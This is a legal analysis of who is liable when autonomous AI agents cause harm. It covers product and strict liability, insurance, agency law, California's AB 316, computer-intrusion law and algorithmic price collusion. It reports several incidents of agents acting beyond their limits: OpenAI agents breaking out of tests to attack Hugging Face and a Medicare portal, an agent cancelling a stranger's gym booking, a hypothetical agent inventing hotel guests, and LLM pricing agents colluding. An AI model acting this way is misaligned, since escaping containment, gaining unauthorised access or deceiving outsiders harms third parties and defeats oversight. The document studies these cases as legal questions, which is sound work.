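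On 21 May 2025 Judge Conway of the federal court in Orlando allowed most of the case to continue. She held that the app was a product so far as the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Setzer's conversations may have harmed him, but in her view only the alleged defects in the app's design made them possible.

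The order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* came at an early stage, when a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and asks whether they could support a claim. The judge did not decide whether the app was defective or caused the death. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that such early successes may give claimants false hope.

Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case before any jury or appeal court had tested the ruling. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties had 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies had also agreed in principle to settle several other families' lawsuits. Later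 claimants can use the ruling to support their arguments, but it is not binding precedent.

Judge Conway's distinction fits a claim about social learning reasonably well. A claim that the tip about invented guests was itself defective would probably fail, because the tip is an idea, but a claim that the agent saved and followed strangers' tips without any check concerns the design. When an agent deletes a folder, the harm comes from what it did, so the comparison with a book is weaker than it was for a chatbot. In many states, the claimant would also have to show that a safer design was feasible, such as an agent that asks a person before adopting a new method. The family would still have difficulty recovering purely financial loss, which American product liability generally leaves to contract and other parts of the law.

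No American court seems to have ruled in 2026 on whether a company is strictly liable for what its agent does on its own. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* mentions a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT, but these concern what the chatbot told people. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) sees essential gaps in liability for agents, especially for model developers.

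### Strict liability for the agent's acts

Even under product liability, the injured person has to show that the agent was defective. A legislature could instead make someone pay whenever an agent causes harm, whether or not it was defective. The law already does this for some animals and activities.

A farmer whose cattle trample a neighbour's crops often has to pay for the damage, even if the fence was good. The keeper of a tiger is liable if it escapes and hurts someone. Under the traditional English and American rule, a dog's owner is strictly liable only after learning that this particular dog is dangerous. If courts applied the dog rule to agents, the travel firm would be strictly liable once it knew that its agent picked up tricks from strangers. The firm would therefore have a reason not to read the agent's notes, where it might find this out. The cattle rule avoids that problem because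 liability doesn't depend on what the farmer knew.

A firm that runs an agent is like an animal's owner in one respect: both choose to keep something that acts by itself. But a skill learned by one agent can spread to ten thousand others overnight, so the firm could face far larger losses than the owner of a dog that learns to open gates.

American courts also impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. They generally ask whether the activity is uncommon and whether it carries a serious risk of physical harm even when people take reasonable care. A booking agent meets neither condition. An experiment with agents trained to break into computers comes closer, although the damage would often be financial rather than physical. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers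 under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. Imposing it would probably require new legislation.

After the Hugging Face attack, a forum post titled *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposed treating whoever deploys a model as if they had performed its actions. The post extends this to criminal liability, and several commenters objected to that extension. One said that he should pay the medical bills if his dog bites someone, but that it would be "deranged" to treat him as if he had bitten the person on purpose. The case for compensation does not depend on criminal liability.

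The main argument for strict liability is that it makes firms account for the harm that remains after they take every reasonable precaution. Under negligence, they can ignore that harm. Suppose access to the booking board earns the travel firm 1,000 euros a season, and the hotels can expect to lose 1,500 euros a season even if the firm is careful. If the firm is liable only for negligence, it would keep the access, because the hotels bear the loss. Under strict liability it would disconnect the board, because it would have to pay the hotels 500 euros more than the access earns. A court would also not have to decide whether using the board was reasonable.

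Strict liability also gives companies less reason to avoid learning about risks. A commenter on the forum post points out that evidence a company gathers about its model's dangers can later help prove that it was negligent. A company that has to pay whether or not it was negligent gains by finding the danger early. This argument is strong for agents that learn socially, because the best evidence is usually in logs and notes that nobody has to keep. OpenAI's staff saw one of the agents' message boards in May 2026, and that knowledge would count against the company in a negligence claim.

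Strict liability also helps the injured person, who would otherwise have to prove a lack of reasonable care when nobody yet agrees on what that requires for agents. The family would have to prove only that the travel firm's agent made the false bookings and that the bookings caused the family's loss. They would still have to find out whose agent it was. They would also be no better off unless the rule covered purely financial loss, which strict liability often does not.

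However, strict liability may be less necessary than its supporters think. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts don't always need to look inside an AI system. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. Fault is harder to infer when learned behaviour looks normal from outside, as each of the false bookings did.

The most common objection to liability without fault is its cost. If firms must pay for every loss an agent causes, some will raise their prices and others will stop offering useful services. That is partly the purpose, since a service may not be worth having if its revenue cannot cover the harm it does. But firms do not receive all the benefits of their agents. A few expensive mistakes might lead a firm to withdraw a cheap agent that helps thousands of people with official forms, even if the agent does far more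 good than harm.

Choosing who should pay is also difficult. The forum post would place liability on the single party best able to prevent harm, which it assumes is whoever deploys the model. That is right in the hotel example, because the travel firm controlled the notes and the board. But if a model follows harmful advice far more readily than competing models do, its developer could prevent more harm than any of the developer's customers could. Lior thinks the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, with a share for those who host and deploy the models. A workable rule might let the injured person claim from the deployer, and let the deployer recover from the developer when the problem lay in the model.

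Strict liability would be hardest on small deployers. A hairdresser who runs an appointment agent on a free model can't examine the model, has no large supplier to share the cost and might lose her business over one claim of 40,000 euros. One commenter predicted that people would set up a separate company just to run the AI. If that company had no assets, an injured person who won in court couldn't collect any damages from it.

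### Compulsory insurance

Car owners in most countries must have insurance, which protects the people they injure and the owners' savings. A commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* suggests requiring AI companies to have insurance too. The European directive does not require manufacturers to insure. It lets member states use compensation schemes, preferably without public money, when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent.

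Insurance would work well if agents caused harm independently of one another. Suppose 1,000 small firms each have a 2% chance a year of causing a loss of 40,000 euros. An insurer can expect about 20 claims, or 800,000 euros. If it charged each firm 1,000 euros, it would collect a million and have 200,000 left for its costs and bad years. It could also offer a discount to firms that keep their agents off public boards or check the agents' notes, which would preserve some of the incentive to be careful.

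Social learning undermines the assumption that the losses are independent. If 400 of those firms' agents install the same harmful skill, the claims come to 16 million euros in one season, which is 16 times the insurer's income. The same could happen if many firms use a model that is vulnerable to a certain kind of advice. Insurers face a similar problem with floods, and they respond by limiting cover, passing part of the risk to other insurers or asking the state to bear the largest losses. But they have long records of floods and almost none of harmful practices spreading between agents. If a legislature made insurance compulsory too early, there might be no insurer willing to sell it to a hairdresser at a price she could afford.

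One compromise would be to require insurance first for agents that can do serious damage, such as those that move large sums or have access to other people's computers, and to cap the coverage of each policy. A public or industry fund could pay for losses above the cap. The booking agent might not be dangerous enough to need insurance under this rule, and the family's compensation would then depend on the travel firm's own money.

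### Proposals in Congress

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). In October, Representative Lori Trahan had put forward a separate draft, the CLAIM Act, to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when agents cause harm (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

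The SAFE AI Act's approach fits the Hugging Face attack closely. OpenAI developed the models and was running them itself, nobody there intended the attack, and Hugging Face had no part in the test. Under such a rule, OpenAI could not avoid liability by arguing that it never chose the target.

The rule fits the hotel example less well. The family is a third party and nobody at the travel firm intended the false bookings, but the developer of the model could see neither the tip nor the note. If "developer" meant only the company that trained the model, the rule would place the loss on a party with little power to prevent it. A broader definition could include the travel firm, which built the agent. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether an action still counts as unintended if somebody posted the tip hoping that other firms' agents would copy it.

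## Whose act it is: tool, employee or representative

A statute like the SAFE AI Act would name the party liable for an agent's actions. Without one, the family in the hotel example has to persuade a court that the travel firm made the false bookings, even though no person at the firm did. Lawyers use the term attribution for treating an agent's act as the act of a person or firm. A court could treat the agent as the firm's tool, compare it to an employee, or regard it as a representative with authority to act for the firm. The choice matters most when an agent does something nobody asked for. A business often escapes liability when a human employee or representative steps outside their role, but it can't make that argument about a tool, because a tool has no role.

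### A tool

If a shop's till adds up a bill wrongly, the shop has overcharged its customer, even if no cashier meant to. On this view, the family only has to prove that the travel firm was using the agent when the agent made the bookings. It doesn't matter where the agent learned the method.

The customer also used the agent, but only indirectly, by ordering a service that the firm provided with it. The firm ran the agent, wrote its instructions and could turn it off, so the bookings were the firm's acts.

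Treating the bookings as the firm's own act is not always enough to make it liable. A firm that has promised to hold no more than two rooms breaks its promise by holding three, whatever its staff knew. But negligence requires carelessness, and software cannot be careless, so the family would have to show that the firm's staff were. The staff could reply that the method came from strangers. The tip therefore does not change whose act the bookings were, but it helps the firm argue that it took reasonable care.

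### An employee

To make an employer vicariously liable, the injured person has to prove the employment, the employee's wrong, and a close enough connection between the wrong and the job. In the 1862 English case *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company*, a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus and damaged it. The company had given its drivers printed instructions not to race or obstruct other buses. It still had to pay, because the driver was doing his job, though in a forbidden way.

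Employers are usually not liable when an employee goes off "on a frolic of their own", a traditional phrase that Mallesons' *Agentic AI* applies to the debate about software. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court decided that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable when an employee with a grudge put the payroll data of almost 100,000 colleagues online.

The booking agent is much more like the bus driver, because it invented guests to get rooms for customers. Practices that agents learn from strangers will often be of this kind, because agents tend to adopt methods that help with their tasks. But if the agent had copied the Moltbook accounts that posted endlessly to create a digital token, and had spent the firm's money on that, a court might call it a frolic. The firm could then avoid paying anyone the agent harmed.

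A more basic obstacle is that software has no legal duties to break. Teubner wanted to remove this obstacle by giving agents a limited legal status. A court could instead ask whether a human clerk who did the same thing would have committed a wrong. This would help the family a good deal, because they would not have to show that anyone at the firm had been careless. Anat Lior defended a similar comparison between AI systems and employees in a 2020 article.

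### A representative

A representative legally binds the person they act for, called the principal, when acting within their authority. Actual authority covers what the representative reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done. Apparent authority covers what an outsider reasonably believes the representative may do, based on what the principal has said or done.

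Instructions to a software agent often leave its authority unclear. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user does not say which platforms the agent may use, whether it may pass work to others, or when it should ask for consent. A human representative would fill such gaps with ordinary assumptions about what people want.

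The booking agent's instructions were to find customers the room they wanted at a good price. No reasonable clerk would read that as permission to invent guests, so the agent had no actual authority to do it. The tip gave it none, because only the principal can enlarge a representative's authority. For the same reason, the "GO" that one OpenAI agent posted to others before the Hugging Face attack gave them no legal authority. Apparent authority does not help the family either. They did not know that the travel firm's agent was sending the bookings, so nothing the firm did could have misled them about the agent's powers.

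A principal can also approve an act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The principal must normally know the important facts. The travel firm did not ratify the bookings merely by collecting its commission, but it probably would have if a manager had read the note in July and let the agent carry on.

Agency law would therefore free the travel firm from liability for the false bookings, at least until somebody there found out about them. Lawyers at Mallesons reach a different result in practice. They note that a principal is generally not liable for a human agent who truly goes rogue, but they classify AI agents as IT systems, which are neither employees nor agents in the legal sense. They advise organisations to assume they will be liable for what their AI agents do.

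### The cancelled place in a fitness class

The Australian case of the gym-booking assistant shows that an agent's authority can depend heavily on the order of events. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* retells it from an August 2026 report by the broadcaster ABC. The user, whom the ABC calls Andrew, ran OpenClaw on one of Anthropic's models and asked it to book a popular class. The agent found that it could book months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew, who was also fourth on a waiting list, asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had already cancelled the first person's booking as a test, and that Andrew was now third.

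In that account, the agent cancelled the stranger's place before Andrew asked for anything like that. Information Age reports that his question came before the cancellation. It also reports considerable public doubt about the whole story, since Andrew works for a company that sells AI products.

If the agent was Andrew's tool, he cancelled the stranger's place in either version, and the remaining question is whether he was careless. If the agent was his representative, what he told it to do matters. An instruction to book a class gives no authority to remove another customer. A request to be moved to the top of the list comes closer to giving that authority, and the security researcher Florian Roth argued that Andrew had in effect asked for a break-in because the gym offered no legitimate way to jump the queue. But a human assistant given that request would be more likely to phone the gym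 than to cancel another customer's place.

Andrew told the agent to undo the cancellation, so he did not ratify it. If he kept the classes the agent had booked beyond the permitted period, he probably ratified those bookings.

The technology lawyer Hayden Delaney told the ABC that only a legal person can be liable. He said this could be the user, the designer of the agent software, the model's developer or even the operator of the booking system. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agent learned the method from anyone. It tried the booking system's functions until one worked, so these problems of authority can arise without social learning.

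### More autonomy and less liability

Kolt discusses the paradox that, if liability follows control, a firm could reduce its liability by giving its software agent more freedom. A homeowner who hires an independent builder is usually not liable for the builder's carelessness, because the builder decides how to do the work. Software that makes more of its own decisions looks more like the builder and less like an employee. On that reasoning, the travel firm could reduce its liability by removing approval steps, which would also increase the danger to hotels.

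The paradox is weaker if courts look at a firm's right to control the agent rather than how much control it exercised, as American law generally does when deciding who counts as an employee. The travel firm could have read the notes on any day of the season, so its failure to read them would not turn the agent into an independent contractor. This answer is less convincing when an agent has picked up a habit through retraining, because the firm may have the right to change the habit but no practical way to do so.

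Courts can also avoid the paradox by basing liability on the job someone has handed over. A federal court in California did this in *Mobley v. Workday*, where the software's greater independence made its supplier more likely to be liable.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, a company whose software screens applications for employers. He was turned down every time. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. He sued Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

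American employment discrimination laws bind employers and define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be such an agent if employers had given it the job of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. The agent would be the company, not its software, but she saw no reason in the statutes to treat a job done by software differently from one done by a person.

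At the hearing, the judge had put a hypothetical case to Workday. A supplier sells employers a tool that, without their knowledge, rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. It seemed to the judge that nobody would be liable if the supplier could not be liable as an agent.

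Judge Lin also considered how little control the employers had over Workday's tools. An earlier court had refused to hold individual supervisors liable alongside their employers, partly because employers control their staff closely and will correct them. Nobody had alleged that Workday's customers controlled its tools that closely, so holding Workday liable would not simply duplicate its customers' liability. According to Mondaq, the court contrasted the tools with spreadsheets and email programs, to which employers delegate no responsibility.

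The decision depends on statutes that mention agents, and no comparable law protects hotels from false bookings. Its reasoning would still be useful if the travel firm had bought a complete booking service and let the supplier choose the rooms. But the firm built its own agent, and the model's developer never took over any booking.

The case is far from a final judgment, and no court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join Mobley's age claim. He had to meet only a low standard for this, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In June 2026 the court let further claims continue. FMG Law mentions a theory that the tools disadvantage disabled people indirectly, through signs such as gaps in employment.

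More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim against Workday. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse nationwide classes for claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. It also argues that applicants report the same results from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

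### Agency law as a specification for software

Courts decide whose act it was after the harm has happened. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), Desai, a law professor, and Riedl, a computer scientist, would use agency law earlier, as a list of harms that engineers should design against. Centuries of disputes have shown that representatives can exceed their authority, serve their own interests and leave outsiders unsure whom they are dealing with. Desai and Riedl think that software can cause the same problems, but that rules for people are the wrong solution, because they work through threats and rewards, and engineers can instead limit what software is able to do.

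One such limit is the application programming interface, or API, the fixed set of requests that a program accepts from another. A payment API that rejects sums above 500 euros enforces the limit on an agent's authority whatever the agent has read. Desai and Riedl also rely on training that makes a model pursue what people value. They find that such training lacks an equivalent of the human representative's duties to be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest, and they want developers to add one. They also want agents to explain themselves after a mistake and before an action, so that the user can step in. They worry that treating software as a human representative supports claims that it has human-level intelligence or even consciousness.

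Limits outside the agent suit social learning well, because nobody has to predict what strangers will teach the agent. If the travel firm's own booking software had accepted only the names of registered customers, the tip about invented guests would have been useless. Such limits can fail, as they did in the gym case. The API checked who was making a reservation or joining a waiting list but not who was cancelling, so the agent could remove the stranger but could not put them back.

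A duty of loyalty would have done little for the hotel or the stranger. Both agents were serving their users, and loyalty to a user does not protect the people on the other side of a transaction. A rule that the agent must not deceive outsiders or interfere with their bookings would help those people more.

### Contracts made by software

A business that lets software deal with customers is usually responsible for what the software does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered advice given by a chatbot on the airline's website. In November 2022, the chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued a ticket. According to another page on the site, the airline gave no such refunds after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and argued, as the tribunal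 understood it, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. It treated the chatbot as part of the website, for which the airline was responsible. The claim was for a careless false statement, not breach of contract. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and as far as anyone knows, the chatbot had not learned its mistake from strangers. But the case shows that a judge may have little patience with a company that blames its own software.

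Some contract rules depend on what a party knew, which is harder to establish when no person took part. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange through a program that priced one ether at 10 bitcoin when it had too little market data. In April 2017 a fault on Quoine's side left the market almost empty. The exchange's software then made other customers buy ether from B2C2 at about 250 times the usual rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day and argued that the contracts were void because of a mistake.

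That argument required B2C2 to have known about the other side's mistake. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had not chosen the price expecting somebody to accept it by mistake, so the contracts stood. Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered the mistake obvious.

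The programs in *Quoine* were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. A programmer's knowledge is a sensible guide to such a program, but a poor one to the booking agent, whose programmers had never heard of invented guests. A court that looked only at the programmers would conclude that the travel firm did not know the guests were invented. If it treated the agent as a representative, it might reach the opposite conclusion, because agency law generally treats what a representative learns on the job as known to the principal. The agent's note could then count as the firm's knowledge.

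The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It has legal force only in countries that enact it. Under the model law, the parties can agree on whose act an automated system's action is. If they have not, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone does not release that person. Under a separate provision, the other party may not rely on an action if it knew or should have known that the user could not reasonably have expected it. For example, a hotel could not enforce an agent's offer to pay 9,000 euros for a 90-euro room.

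The family had no reason to suspect that the bookings were false, so under these rules they could treat the bookings as the travel firm's. A contract claim might be their best way to get compensation, because damages for breach normally include lost income and tort's restriction on purely financial loss would not apply. They would have to identify a promise that the firm broke. Cancelling before six was allowed, but if the limit on bookings per guest was part of the contract, exceeding it was a breach. Suppose the firm could properly have held the rooms for 80 of the 320 lost nights. The family could then claim for the other 240, or 30,000 euros.

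The travel firm's contract with the model's developer would affect only who bears the loss between the two of them. Australian suppliers often use contract clauses to try to put the risk on the customer who uses their AI, according to Morrissey, Mellifont and Maxwell, but no court has tested whether those clauses are enforceable.

### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California has barred the argument that Air Canada tried, along with several versions of it. The governor approved Assembly Bill 316 in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. As reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, it forbids such a defendant to use the autonomy defence, the argument that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Trade unions supported the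 bill, while the technology association TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*.

Defendants keep every other defence, including evidence about cause and foreseeability, and may still show that another person or entity was at fault. The state senate clarified this in an amendment in September 2025. If the hotel were in California, the law would affect the travel firm's likely arguments as follows:

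| The travel firm's argument | Under AB 316 |
|---|---|
| The agent decided to invent guests by itself, so the firm did not cause the loss | Barred |
| Nobody could have foreseen that the agent would pick up such a practice | Allowed |
| The agent would have done the same even if the firm had taken more care | Allowed |
| The firms whose agents posted the tip were at fault | Allowed |

If a careless caretaker leaves a door unlocked and a burglar walks in, a court may decide that the burglar's free choice caused the theft, not the unlocked door. AB 316 probably stops a defendant from making the same argument about software. A court also could not assign part of the fault to the agent, because it is neither a person nor a legal entity.

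A firm that may not tell the jury that its agent acted alone can still argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent did, and can use much of the same evidence to do so. Social learning strengthens the remaining defences, because the firm can blame strangers and point to an unusual chain of events. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted", which seems right. But Baker Botts goes too far when it adds that accountability now shifts to those who built, modified or deployed the AI, because the law removes one defence without creating new grounds to sue.

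The family would still have to prove that the travel firm owed them a duty, was careless and caused a loss that Californian law compensates. California allows claims for purely financial loss somewhat more readily than most states. Its highest court let a restaurant sue a builder for business it lost through the builder's delays, in *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), but in 2019 it rejected claims from businesses that had lost income because of a nearby gas leak. AB 316 does not affect which of these cases the hotel case resembles. If the firm had taken every reasonable precaution, the family would lose a negligence claim even if the firm never mentioned its agent's autonomy.

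The word "used" also covers ordinary users. If the fitness class had been in California, Andrew could not have defended himself by saying that the agent cancelled the stranger's place on its own. He could still have argued that he did not foresee the cancellation, and that the booking company was at fault for letting anyone cancel anyone else's reservation. The stranger would have had to prove that Andrew was careless, perhaps because he let the agent act without his approval, and that first place on a waiting list was worth some money. They would also have had to find out why they lost the place, which nobody appears to have told them.

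## Laws that require intent or agreement

Many laws, unlike negligence, depend on what someone at the travel firm was thinking. Computer intrusion and fraud are normally crimes only if the defendant had a particular state of mind, called the mental element, and price-fixing requires an agreement between competitors. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* describes a guilty mind as what separates wrongful from innocent acts in most of criminal law. If an agent has picked up a harmful practice from strangers, there may be nobody with a guilty mind.

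Many criminal codes use some version of four mental states. The examples below concern a manager at the travel firm in the hotel example.

| Mental state | Meaning | The manager |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wants the result | Lets the false bookings continue in order to empty a hotel |
| Knowledge | Is practically certain of the facts | Has read the agent's note and knows the guests do not exist |
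| Recklessness | Is aware of a serious risk and unreasonably takes it | Suspects from the cancellations that the guests are invented, and does nothing |
| Negligence | Should have noticed the risk but did not | Never looks at the cancellations |

### Computer intrusion in the United States

The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) lists its main offences, which include intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it, access with intent to defraud, and knowingly sending code to intentionally cause damage. Under Justice Department guidance, prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

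Laws that require intent or agreement fit the Hugging Face attack poorly, because nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, said he would not consider a charge under the present statute. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached. He is right, but the replacement supplies what the agents lack, a mind that the law recognises. An American company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

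Cohen and colleagues suggest a way round the problem. One provision punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and thereby "recklessly causes damage". They argue that if a model is good at hacking, it could be reckless to run it with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside world.

But in that provision, recklessness applies only to the damage, and the access must still be intentional. The two cited precedents do not solve this problem. Robert Morris, convicted over a self-copying program he released in 1988, did not mean to damage anything, but he wrote the program to enter other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), the carmaker deliberately sent a software update to its customers' cars. OpenAI, by contrast, deliberately started a test that it believed was isolated. The statute also defines damage as harm to the integrity or availability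 of data or a system, so copying private files may not count.

A company that suffers a loss can sue under the same Act, but only if it proves a violation, including the mental element. The Act also expressly excludes claims for negligently designed software. Hugging Face would therefore probably do better with an ordinary negligence claim.

Anthropic would be harder to convict than OpenAI. Its models entered the systems of three organisations after what the company called a "misconfiguration" left test environments connected to the internet. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access. If the staff also believed this, they did not consciously risk an intrusion. OpenAI knew before the July attack that its agents had taken over a service that their isolation partly depended on.

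Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks that only the first company could plausibly plead ignorance, and that after several incidents another one is "at a minimum knowing". This is a better argument for recklessness than for knowledge, because a company may know that agents sometimes break out of tests without knowing that one will break into somebody else's servers during a particular test. The argument would be strong if Congress made it a crime to cause unauthorised access recklessly, but the Act does not currently criminalise this. An executive order of June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases in which people use AI to access computers illegally. It may lead to more prosecutions, but it does not change what prosecutors have to prove.

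Intent is much easier to prove when a company sends its agent to a website on purpose. In March 2026 a federal court ordered the AI company Perplexity to stop using its browser agent to help people shop on Amazon, according to the lawyer Zefang Wu. Perplexity meant its agent to visit Amazon, so the dispute was about authorisation. Ropes & Gray (2026) interpreted a decision in the case to mean that much depends on whether the user's own device or the AI itself communicates with the website's servers. On that reading, the Act gives websites little protection from unwanted agents, so they have to rely on contracts and technical barriers.

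### The Medicare breach and Australian law

AustLII's *Computer-Based Crime* describes Australia's computer offences, in Part 10.7 of the Criminal Code, as focusing on intent and outcome. Under section 478.1, a person commits an offence by causing unauthorised access to restricted data if they intend to cause the access and know that it is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Causation is the easiest element to prove, because the Code requires only that the person's conduct "substantially contributes" to the access. Running the agent that entered the Medicare portal probably meets that test.

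If a person had done what the agent did, prosecutors would have had a promising case. In its email to the Australian authorities, reproduced by Information Age, OpenAI said that the model found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password, read program files and settings, and then created a small test file. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its models accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". That admission helps to prove that the access was unauthorised, but not that any employee knew of it in June. The company's security team did not record the breach until August.

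In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could be criminally charged (Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*, 2026). Some experts wanted charges (Information Age, *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, 2026). By 10 November it was clear that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties over the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

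American officials have so far investigated the Hugging Face attack without charging anyone. In August, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama's attorney general then subpoenaed the company (Four Signals, 2026, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama AG over Hugging Face hack*). In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). He was not using the word in its legal sense, but a charge of recklessness would depend on what those leaders knew, and his inquiry could produce evidence of that.

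### Prices that rise without an agreement

Competition law in the United States and the European Union forbids rivals from agreeing on prices but generally allows them to watch each other's prices and respond. The owner of a petrol station may keep the price high because they expect the owner across the road to match any cut. If both owners think this way, drivers pay more although nobody has broken the law. The ban on agreements works well enough when people use software to carry one out. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty to agreeing with rivals to coordinate their prices through pricing software.

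Pricing programs can reach the same result when nobody has agreed to anything. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. Each program kept a table that gave an estimated long-term value to every price it could charge, depending on the prices both firms had charged in the previous round. After each round it updated the entry for the price it had just used:

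new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit this round + δ × best value available next round)

Here α sets how quickly the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to future profit. The program usually chose the price with the highest value but sometimes tried one at random, less often over time. The programs could not send messages, and their instructions did not mention cooperation.

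The researchers measured the outcome by how far profits rose above the competitive level:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If a firm would earn 100 euros under competition and 150 as part of a monopoly, a Δ of 80% means it earns 140. With two programs, Δ was typically between 70% and 90%. In the main set-up, it was 64% with three programs and 56% with four.

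The researchers tested whether prices were high only because the programs had failed to learn how to compete. They forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and over the next several rounds both prices rose back to roughly where they had been. The programs had therefore learned to punish price cuts, which is also how human cartels hold together. But learning this took hundreds of thousands of rounds in a market where costs and demand never changed, and a hotel that changed its prices once a day would need centuries to go through that many rounds.

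Evidence from German petrol stations, which change their prices many times a day, suggests that real programs can learn something similar. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied the effect of pricing software that became widely available there in 2017. No list of users existed, so they looked for stations that had suddenly begun to change prices more often and respond faster to rivals. Stations that adopt software may also differ from others in other ways, and the researchers tried to correct for this by using adoption decisions across a whole brand. In the 2020 version of the study, margins rose by about 9% at stations with local competitors and did not rise at stations without any. Where there were only two stations, margins did not change if one adopted the software but rose by 28% if both did, which would turn a margin of 10 cents a litre into 12.8 cents.

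The increase began about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which fits programs that slowly learn not to undercut each other. Better demand forecasting alone would not easily explain this, because a station that adopted the software alone should also have gained. But the researchers inferred which stations had adopted it and could not see inside the programs.

Language models do not need the long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds in a market much like Calvano's. Each agent received the recent history of prices and sales and wrote plans and insights to read in the next round, a simple form of persistent memory. The agents soon reached prices well above the competitive level. Neither version of their instructions mentioned collusion, but the version that encouraged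 them to think about undercutting a rival led to lower prices than the one that stressed not endangering profit. The researchers also found that concerns about a price war in the agents' plans helped keep prices high.

A manager could choose either version without knowing how it would affect prices. The agents' plans would be interesting evidence, but they would record what a program wrote, not an agreement between two companies.

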